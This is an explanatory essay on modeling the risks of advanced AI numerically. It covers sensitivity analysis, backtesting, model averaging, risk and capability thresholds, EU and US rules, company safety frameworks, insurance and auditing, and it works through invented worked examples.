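The reactor calculation worked as well as it did because there are failure records for pumps and valves even when there are none for meltdowns. A new plant uses many of the same kinds of parts as older ones, so those records carry over. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* explains why this approach does not transfer to AI models. Developers fit billions or trillions of numbers to data, so nobody has a blueprint showing what each part does, and an analyst can't look up how often the "refusal part" of a language model fails. Engineers can also list most of the ways a reactor might melt down, whereas a general-purpose AI system encounters situations its developers never considered.

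The analogy is stronger for some AI risks than for others. A ransomware attack includes stages outside the AI model, such as getting past a company's email filter, and records exist for some of them. Loss of control depends almost entirely on the AI system's own behaviour, so models of that risk can draw on the least outside evidence.

### Changing the inputs

Analysts can learn something about a risk model before any event occurs by using sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes when they change the inputs. In the earlier invented example of extortion, 24 criminal groups each made 8 attempts a year, with a 7 per cent chance of success and damage of $2.2 million per success. The total damage was $29.6 million a year. An analyst could give each of these inputs a plausible range and vary one at a time.

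| Input | Plausible range | Yearly damage | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 15 to 40 | $18 million to $49 million | 2.7 |
| Attempts per group | 6 to 10 | $22 million to $37 million | 1.7 |
| Probability of success | 2 to 20% | $8 million to $84 million | 10 |
| Damage per success | $1.5 million to $3 million | $20 million to $40 million | 2 |

The probability of success matters most, so better evidence about it would help most. An error in the number of attempts would matter much less. But varying one input at a time can be falsely reassuring. None of these single changes takes the damage above $100 million, yet 40 groups with a 20 per cent chance of success would cause $141 million in damage. The damage ranges from $2.7 million with every input at its lowest value to $240 million with every input at its highest.

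Sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion is fragile, but a stable conclusion may still be false because an input's true value lies outside the range tested or because the model omits a factor. The Reactor Safety Study had no input for operators turning off the pumps, so varying its other inputs would not have revealed that risk.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the ranking of causes stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. In the extortion example, AI multiplied the number of attempts by 1.6 and the probability of success by 1.75. If a second panel chose 2 and 1.4 instead and agreed about everything else, both panels would find that AI makes the damage 3.7 times as high, because each pair of numbers multiplies to 2.8. But the first panel would attribute 43 per cent of the increase to more successful attacks and 36 per cent to more frequent ones,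 while the second would attribute 26 and 53 per cent. A developer following the first panel would try to stop its AI model from improving attacks, and one following the second would limit how many attacks a user could launch. Comparing only the totals would miss this disagreement. A stable ranking is a good sign, but experts who share a mistaken belief will also produce one.

### Testing a model on smaller harms

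Backtesting compares a model's estimates with events that have already happened. It can't use catastrophes that never occurred, but a ransomware model should also predict the ordinary attacks that companies suffer every year. The extortion example implies about 13 successful attacks a year. If the attacks are independent, the actual number should fall between 7 and 21 in about 95 per cent of years, so 30 successful attacks in one year would be strong evidence that the model was wrong.

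The comparison is fair only if the analyst did not use the same records to build the model. Its result also depends on what share of attacks victims report. Eight reported attacks would fit the model well if victims report 60 per cent of attacks, but would suggest that the model's estimate is far too low if they report 20 per cent. Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues said that sources also differ widely on damage, which makes a backtest hard even where records exist.

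A model can also predict small harms accurately and large ones badly. Suppose two models predict ten attacks a year that cost at least $10 million. With each tenfold increase in cost, attacks become ten times rarer in the first model and thirty times rarer in the second. The first model therefore predicts an attack costing at least $10 billion once every 100 years, and the second predicts one every 2,700 years. An analyst can't distinguish the models by counting attacks that cost at least $10 million, but might by counting those that cost at least $100 million, because the first model predicts ten of these per decade and the second about three. Even then, the analyst has to assume that the largest attacks follow the same pattern as the mid-sized ones.

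Nobody appears to have published a comparison of an AI risk model with the events of 2026. SaferAI published nine cyber risk models in December 2025, before any of those events, so they would be good candidates. An analyst would first have to establish what the attackers' AI could do, since the estimates depend on it, and then find figures for each type of attack. The attack on Hugging Face would not be evidence for or against any of the estimates, because it falls outside all nine scenarios.

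### Testing one step at a time

Researchers can also test part of a risk model with a controlled trial. If a model includes a 70 per cent chance that attackers complete one stage with AI, but only 40 per cent of volunteers complete a realistic version of that stage, the analyst has reason to question the estimate. A trial of this kind showed that experts had overestimated how many novices would finish a set of laboratory tasks with AI.

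Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial's results with the model's estimate before adding the trial's data to the model. Otherwise the estimate will match the results because it is already based on them.

Even if the estimate for each stage is accurate, the overall estimate may not be, because small errors multiply and separate trials can't show whether people who complete one stage are unusually likely to complete the next. A trial that puts the same volunteers through two consecutive stages would help test this.

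### Averaging several models

Participants at the workshop expected AI risk analysis to need many models rather than one. Bayesian model averaging is a way to combine them. Each model starts with a weight, and models that gave a higher probability to what then happened gain weight:

new weight = (old weight × probability the model gave to the data) ÷ (sum of that product over all the models)

Suppose three models start with equal weights, and four large attacks occur in the first year.

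| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large attacks expected in a year | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Probability given to exactly four | 9.0% | 17.5% | 1.9% |
| New weight | 31.7% | 61.7% | 6.6% |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

With equal weights, the average chance of a catastrophe is about 1.9 per cent. With the new weights it is 0.67 per cent, and about half of that still comes from model C. The new weights are based entirely on large attacks, which may be weak evidence of which model gives the right chance of a catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because by itself it would change equal weights only to about 34, 34 and 32 per cent.

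Jackson and colleagues point out that in weather forecasting this method produces well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unweighted models do. But weather forecasters can score their models against new outcomes every day. The formula also assumes that one of the models is right, so it can't correct an omission they all share.

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Bartel notes that a German study of the Biblis nuclear plant used techniques similar to those of Rasmussen's American team and found similar results. This is some evidence that the American team made no gross mistake in its calculations, but both teams could have overlooked the same kind of accident. Suppose each of two models has a 20 per cent chance of putting the risk more than ten times too low. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is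 4 per cent. If any such error would come from faulty data that both use, the chance is still 20 per cent.

Independent models of AI risk may be hard to find. Researchers behind the two leading proposals, SaferAI's scenarios and the Bayesian network for setting thresholds, wrote the workshop paper together. Comparing a model built from insurance claims with one built from trials would be more informative, provided that separate teams built them without seeing each other's results. If the models disagreed, the analysts could look for the assumption responsible.

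### Agreeing on what to do first

Models can disagree about total damage and still agree on which safeguard is best. In this invented example, the totals differ 25-fold.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage without new safeguards | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Prevented by checking users' identities | $80 million | $1.5 billion |
| Prevented by giving defenders early access | $50 million | $1.2 billion |
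| Prevented by limiting each user's requests | $20 million | $300 million |

Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. The NRC made a similar distinction in 1979, when it allowed its staff to keep using the Reactor Safety Study for comparisons. If these safeguards cost the same and a developer can afford only one, it should check identities whichever model is right. But if the checks cost $100 million a year, they are worth the money only if model 2 is right, so the developer still needs to know roughly how large the total is.

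### Keeping a register of assumptions

A risk model that is reasonable when analysts build it can be wrong a year later. Workshop participants wanted analysts to record the assumption behind each number, the evidence for it and their confidence in it, so that they can see what to change when new information arrives. A register of assumptions for the extortion model might include these entries.

| Assumption | Source | Confidence | Revise if |
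|---|---|---|---|
| People direct every attack | Incident reports up to 2025 | Medium | Investigators confirm an attack by AI agents acting on their own |
| Attackers can get around the AI model's safeguards | Published jailbreaks | High | Skilled testers repeatedly fail to do so |
| 7 per cent of attempts succeed | Estimates from three experts | Low | A trial or a new set of cases gives a different figure |
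| Companies' defences stay as they are | None | Low | A survey finds that many have adopted a new defence |

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have triggered the first entry. If the register also lists every estimate that depends on each assumption, the analyst can immediately find the affected numbers. Someone has to watch for the triggers, though, and an AI model's developer holds some of the evidence, such as logs of how attackers use the model.

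The register needs checking against experience, as criticism of nuclear risk assessments shows. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that the assessments assumed plants always met safety requirements, although inspectors and operators reported more than a thousand violations a year. It also complained that they assumed reactor vessels could not fail, although the Yankee Rowe plant had to shut down because its vessel had become brittle. These examples come from a critic, but they show how an analyst can find a faulty assumption before a meltdown.

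Participants generally agreed that a risk model should be revised whenever important new evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. A yearly review is still useful because nobody can set a trigger for an assumption that was never written down, such as the assumption that operators would leave the pumps on.

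## Can the numbers support decisions on release and regulation?

A company about to release an AI model has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and a regulator may have to decide whether to stop the release. Both usually use a limit to decide. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on what a model can do from limits on the harm it may cause.

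A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a developer or regulator requires action. For example, a regulator might prohibit any release that would raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

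Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

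AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, because they can test what an AI model can do far more reliably than they can estimate the resulting harm. Koessler and colleagues think this is right for now, but recommend using risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

Suppose a regulator accepts up to $25 million a year in added damage from one kind of cyberattack. Analysts use a risk model to estimate the damage at four levels of ability, and they expect the available safeguards to prevent 70 per cent of it. All the figures are invented.

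| Hardest hacking task the AI model can solve | Added yearly damage without safeguards | Added yearly damage with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $2 million | $0.6 million |
| 1 hour | $9 million | $2.7 million |
| 4 hours | $30 million | $9 million |
| 10 hours | $70 million | $21 million |

The capability threshold is therefore the four-hour task. A developer must add the safeguards if its AI model can solve this task, and can check whether it does by running a hacking test, without estimating any damage.

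The damage estimates are still uncertain, however. If the analysts' figures are three times too low, an AI model that solves only the one-hour task already adds $27 million a year in damage without safeguards, and one that solves the four-hour task adds the same amount even with them. The hacking test would not reveal this error. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them. A developer should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several safeguards in case one fails.

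The main benefit of this approach is that analysts can argue about acceptable damage before the company has a finished product it wants to sell. Using the same unit for different risks also makes limits easier to compare. Without a common unit, a developer might adopt expensive safeguards against biological misuse while accepting a much larger risk from cyberattacks.

### Choosing the limit

Regulators in other industries have mostly copied one another's risk limits, according to Koessler and colleagues. But the limits vary widely for accidents that kill many people. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, so an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any limit in that range.

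The alternative is to weigh benefits against harms directly. Maritime regulators did this by dividing airlines' revenue, their measure of aviation's benefit, by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applying the same ratio to ships. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefit because a scientific discovery made with AI can be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

How strict a limit is also depends on how many scenarios it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. If an AI company could choose its own categories, it could exploit separate limits by splitting its risk into more categories. Ten risks each just below 1 in 10,000 add up to about 1 in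 1,000.

The period a risk limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A limit that counted only harm in the first year after release would exclude harm from a weapon that an attacker started developing on the day of release and finished three years later.

### Median, mean or 95th percentile?

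Suppose a regulator limits added damage to an average of $1 billion a year. Analysts' median estimate for a new AI model is $200 million, but they see a 5 per cent chance that the true average is above $5 billion. If their uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, its mean is about $1.4 billion.

| Figure compared with the limit | Estimate | Limit of $1 billion | Limit of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
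| Median | $200 million | Release | Release |
| Mean | $1.4 billion | Do not release | Release |
| 95th percentile | $5 billion | Do not release | Do not release |

The same estimate can therefore justify either decision. A company could truthfully say that the damage will probably be a fifth of the $1 billion limit, and a critic could reply, just as truthfully, that the expected damage exceeds that limit.

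The median is a bad choice for severe harms because it ignores how large the damage could be in the worse half of cases. If the 95th percentile rose from $5 billion to $50 billion, the median could stay at $200 million. The mean makes sense for a regulator who wants to limit total damage over many decisions, but it depends heavily on the largest values, for which there is the least evidence. Using the 95th percentile guards against underestimates, but could block a useful AI model simply because nobody has studied it enough.

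Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper limits. Using the 95th percentile also gives developers a reason to pay for evidence. If a trial left the median at $200 million but lowered the 95th percentile to $800 million, the mean would fall to about $285 million and the AI model would meet the $1 billion limit by all three measures. If the limit applied only to the median, the trial would not change the decision.

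But a range can also be narrow because the people who supplied it were overconfident. SaferAI's simulated experts, for example, gave narrower ranges than human experts, so a developer might meet a limit on the 95th percentile just by using simulated experts. A regulator who sets such a limit has to check the width of the range as carefully as the best guess.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". One way to demonstrate compliance is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission has confirmed is adequate for this purpose. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter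 would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

Measure 3.3 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to model systemic risks with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code does not define this term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it should mean.

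Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. A company can therefore comply without calculating a numerical probability. It can also use the kind of matrix that Cox showed can rank hazards in the wrong order.

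Under Measure 4.1, companies must sort risks into tiers defined by what their models can do, and may add risk estimates to the definitions. These tiers match the advice from Koessler and colleagues to rely mainly on capability thresholds, but the Code makes the risk threshold behind them optional. Companies must also explain how using the tiers keeps risks acceptable, and allow a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. The margin serves much the same purpose as using the 95th percentile, but the Code doesn't specify its size. Measure 4.2 forbids a company to proceed until the risks are acceptable.

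California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they will manage them. Jackson and colleagues describe these as risks that could plausibly contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability. Its sharp boundary also means that one attack causing $1.1 billion in damage counts, but ten causing $900 million each do not.

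New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks covering severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these three sets of rules has a numerical limit on probability like the one in aviation.

### What developers publish

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. By late 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks describing how they would manage such risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

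None of the twelve stated an acceptable level of risk in terms of both probability and severity. Some gave numbers for severity alone. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's figures are much higher than xAI's, but nobody can tell which company accepts more risk without knowing the probability of harm each one accepts. Suppose xAI accepted a 1 in 100 yearly chance of 100 deaths and OpenAI accepted a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 5,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths a year would be 1 for xAI and 0.05 for OpenAI. If the two companies swapped probabilities, it would be 0.001 for xAI and 50 for OpenAI.

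The thresholds that trigger action were also mostly defined in words, such as "meaningful uplift", rather than numbers. OpenAI had one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that improves itself. It would be met if progress equal to a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

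A low score does not prove that a company manages risk badly. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so a company may do more than it promises, and its reports on individual models may contain figures that its framework lacks. But these reports can also use words instead of figures. Beam's developer, for example, described the model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited". The criteria were also demanding. They came from a proposal that adapts other industries' practices to AI, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. But a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

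Thresholds set in advance also help only if companies keep them. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, and in August it published a final framework without them. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

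California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is very hard to violate.

Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released something equally dangerous, on the grounds that its own release would then add little risk. Koessler and colleagues had warned that each company might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office told the Code's signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026), but companies can still argue about which circumstances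 are exceptional.

### The case against relying on numbers

A probability such as 0.0018 looks like a measurement even if it is the product of three guesses. Assessors can avoid this false precision by reporting a range, but a range shows whether an AI model meets a risk limit only if the limit lies outside it. Suppose they put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The model would pass a limit of 1 in 500 and fail a limit of 1 in 20,000. A limit of 1 in 3,000 falls inside the range, so the model might pass or fail. The regulator could then require more tests or make the company notify its board of directors. Koessler and colleagues suggest both as less severe responses than a ban when a threshold is crossed.

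Numbers can also hide value judgments. Suppose one AI model might enable a fraud that costs $2 billion and kills nobody, and another might enable an attack that kills 100 people and does $200 million in other damage. If the two are equally likely, the attack is the greater risk only if the analyst values a life at more than $18 million. Readers who saw only the dollar totals would not know that the ranking depended on this moral judgment.

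Deciding which harms to include is another such choice. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts harm caused by malicious users but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. The rule is practical because job losses are hard to trace to one AI model. But it could make a model that puts a million people out of work look safer than one that helps a few criminals.

Some harms, such as discrimination, disinformation and damage to public trust, are hard to count even when everyone agrees that they matter. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may want to start with deaths and other harms that are easier to measure, but say regulators should not neglect the rest. Neglect is a real danger, because a company that must keep expected deaths below a limit will spend its safety budget on preventing deaths.

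Regulators could combine probabilities with fixed prohibitions. The AI Act already bans some uses of AI, whatever their expected harm. Jackson and colleagues compare this approach to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. A ban works best on something a person chooses to do, such as selling a prohibited product, because an inspector can check whether that person did it. Outcomes are harder to ban. Under a rule that no AI model may ever help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator would still have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, which means judging how probable such help is.

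Developers' incentives are a bigger problem than any of these, because the company that wants to release an AI model is usually the one that estimates the model's risk. If an attack has five stages and the company sets the probability of each stage 20 per cent too low, the overall probability is about a third of its true value (0.8⁵ is 0.33), yet no single figure would look unreasonable to a reviewer. Gasiola and colleagues' worry about "risk hacking" applies here too, and a firm limit on risk makes the problem worse because it rewards any estimate that falls just below the limit.

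Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different person assess each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total towards the answer they want. But separate assessors could easily overlook a cause that several stages share, and the total would then be too low.

These are good reasons not to let one number decide a release, but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether, because words such as "moderate" have the same problems and make them harder to find. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these value judgements implicitly whenever they release an AI model.

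### Using a risk model in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For AI, the argument may be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has one, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or produce probabilities on their own. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for them.

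In the earlier extortion example, AI raised the yearly damage from $8 million to $29.6 million, an increase of $21.6 million. If the limit on added damage is $10 million, safeguards have to prevent at least 54 per cent of the increase. The risk model thus replaces a vague claim that the safeguards are "adequate" with one that testers can investigate.

Suppose tests show that the safeguards stop 80 per cent of criminal groups from getting any help. The remaining damage could still be too high, because the groups that get through may be the most skilled. If they account for 60 per cent of the added damage, the safeguards prevent only 40 per cent of it, and the remaining $13 million is above the limit. A reviewer who could see each step of the argument would know to ask which groups got through, but one who saw only the 80 per cent figure might not.

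However, the developer normally writes the safety case and has an incentive to make it persuasive. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep risk below the level it was willing to accept. Some referred to safety cases, but a reference alone does not give others an argument they can check.

### What an insurer would need to know

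Insurers have a direct financial interest in accurate estimates, because they lose money if premiums are too low and customers if premiums are too high. A hospital's ransomware insurance may pay out whether or not the attackers used AI, so its price can reflect AI's effect on the number and cost of attacks without anyone having to identify that effect. A policy that excluded AI-assisted attacks would be harder to apply, because victims often can't tell whether the attackers used AI.

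Claims records are useful only if next year resembles the years they cover, and new AI models can make them outdated within months. A harder problem is that many customers may depend on the same AI model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim every year.

| | Claims are independent | One flaw affects every client |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
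| Claims in a typical year | About $10 million | None |
| Claims in the worst year in 100 | About $18 million | $1 billion |

An insurer with $100 million in reserves could comfortably cover the independent claims, but claims from the shared flaw would bankrupt it. Charging every client the expected $10,000 would not keep it solvent, so it would have to limit its total payout, buy insurance of its own or exclude claims from shared flaws. Analysts can therefore learn something about common and moderate losses from insurance prices, but little about losses above a policy's payout limit.

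### Who should build the risk models, and who should check them?

No single organisation has all the information a risk model needs. Developers know what their AI models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in a country's defences. Some participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought developers should at least produce the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should use independent information to challenge or extend them. This puts most of the cost on the companies that profit from the AI, but it lets them choose the first scenarios and numbers. Evaluators should therefore be free to add scenarios as well as check the developer's calculations.

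Workshop participants also thought that an organisation should not audit a developer that pays it for other services. SaferAI's work shows why, since it helped the technology company G42 to write its framework and then gave that framework the third-highest score of the twelve. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check for bias, but a regulator would want an auditor without such a connection. Assigning auditors at random would also stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

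Few companies have strong checks of their own. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed mentioned no role for internal auditors, and none included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Companies that follow the EU Code, however, must not retaliate against qualifying evaluators who test a model in good faith, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

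Once several groups have built risk models, someone has to compare them. Workshop participants discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines results from many independent models. But they noted that the IPCC needs consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. A body that needed every major AI developer and government to agree on a risk estimate would face the same pressure. Publishing the separate estimates instead of a single agreed figure could reduce that pressure.

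### How much to disclose

A detailed risk model of a biological attack shows the stage at which attackers most often fail, so it might help an attacker. Workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply only to one setting.

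Publishing a risk model's structure would let outsiders notice a missing scenario, but not a probability that is 20 per cent too low. Since a company can most easily hide favourable assumptions in the numbers, auditors need to see every number and the evidence for it. A company might publish the scenarios, a range for the total risk and the auditor's opinion, and give the probabilities for each stage only to the auditor and the regulator.

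Companies may also keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. If a developer tells a regulator about a dangerous scenario it can't yet guard against, and an attack follows, victims could use the report as evidence that the company knew. Participants therefore suggested a safe harbour, or legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up as a neutral channel because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. The legal protection should cover reporting a risk, but not releasing the AI model despite that risk. Otherwise a company that reported a risk and did nothing about it could be better off than one that had never looked for risks.
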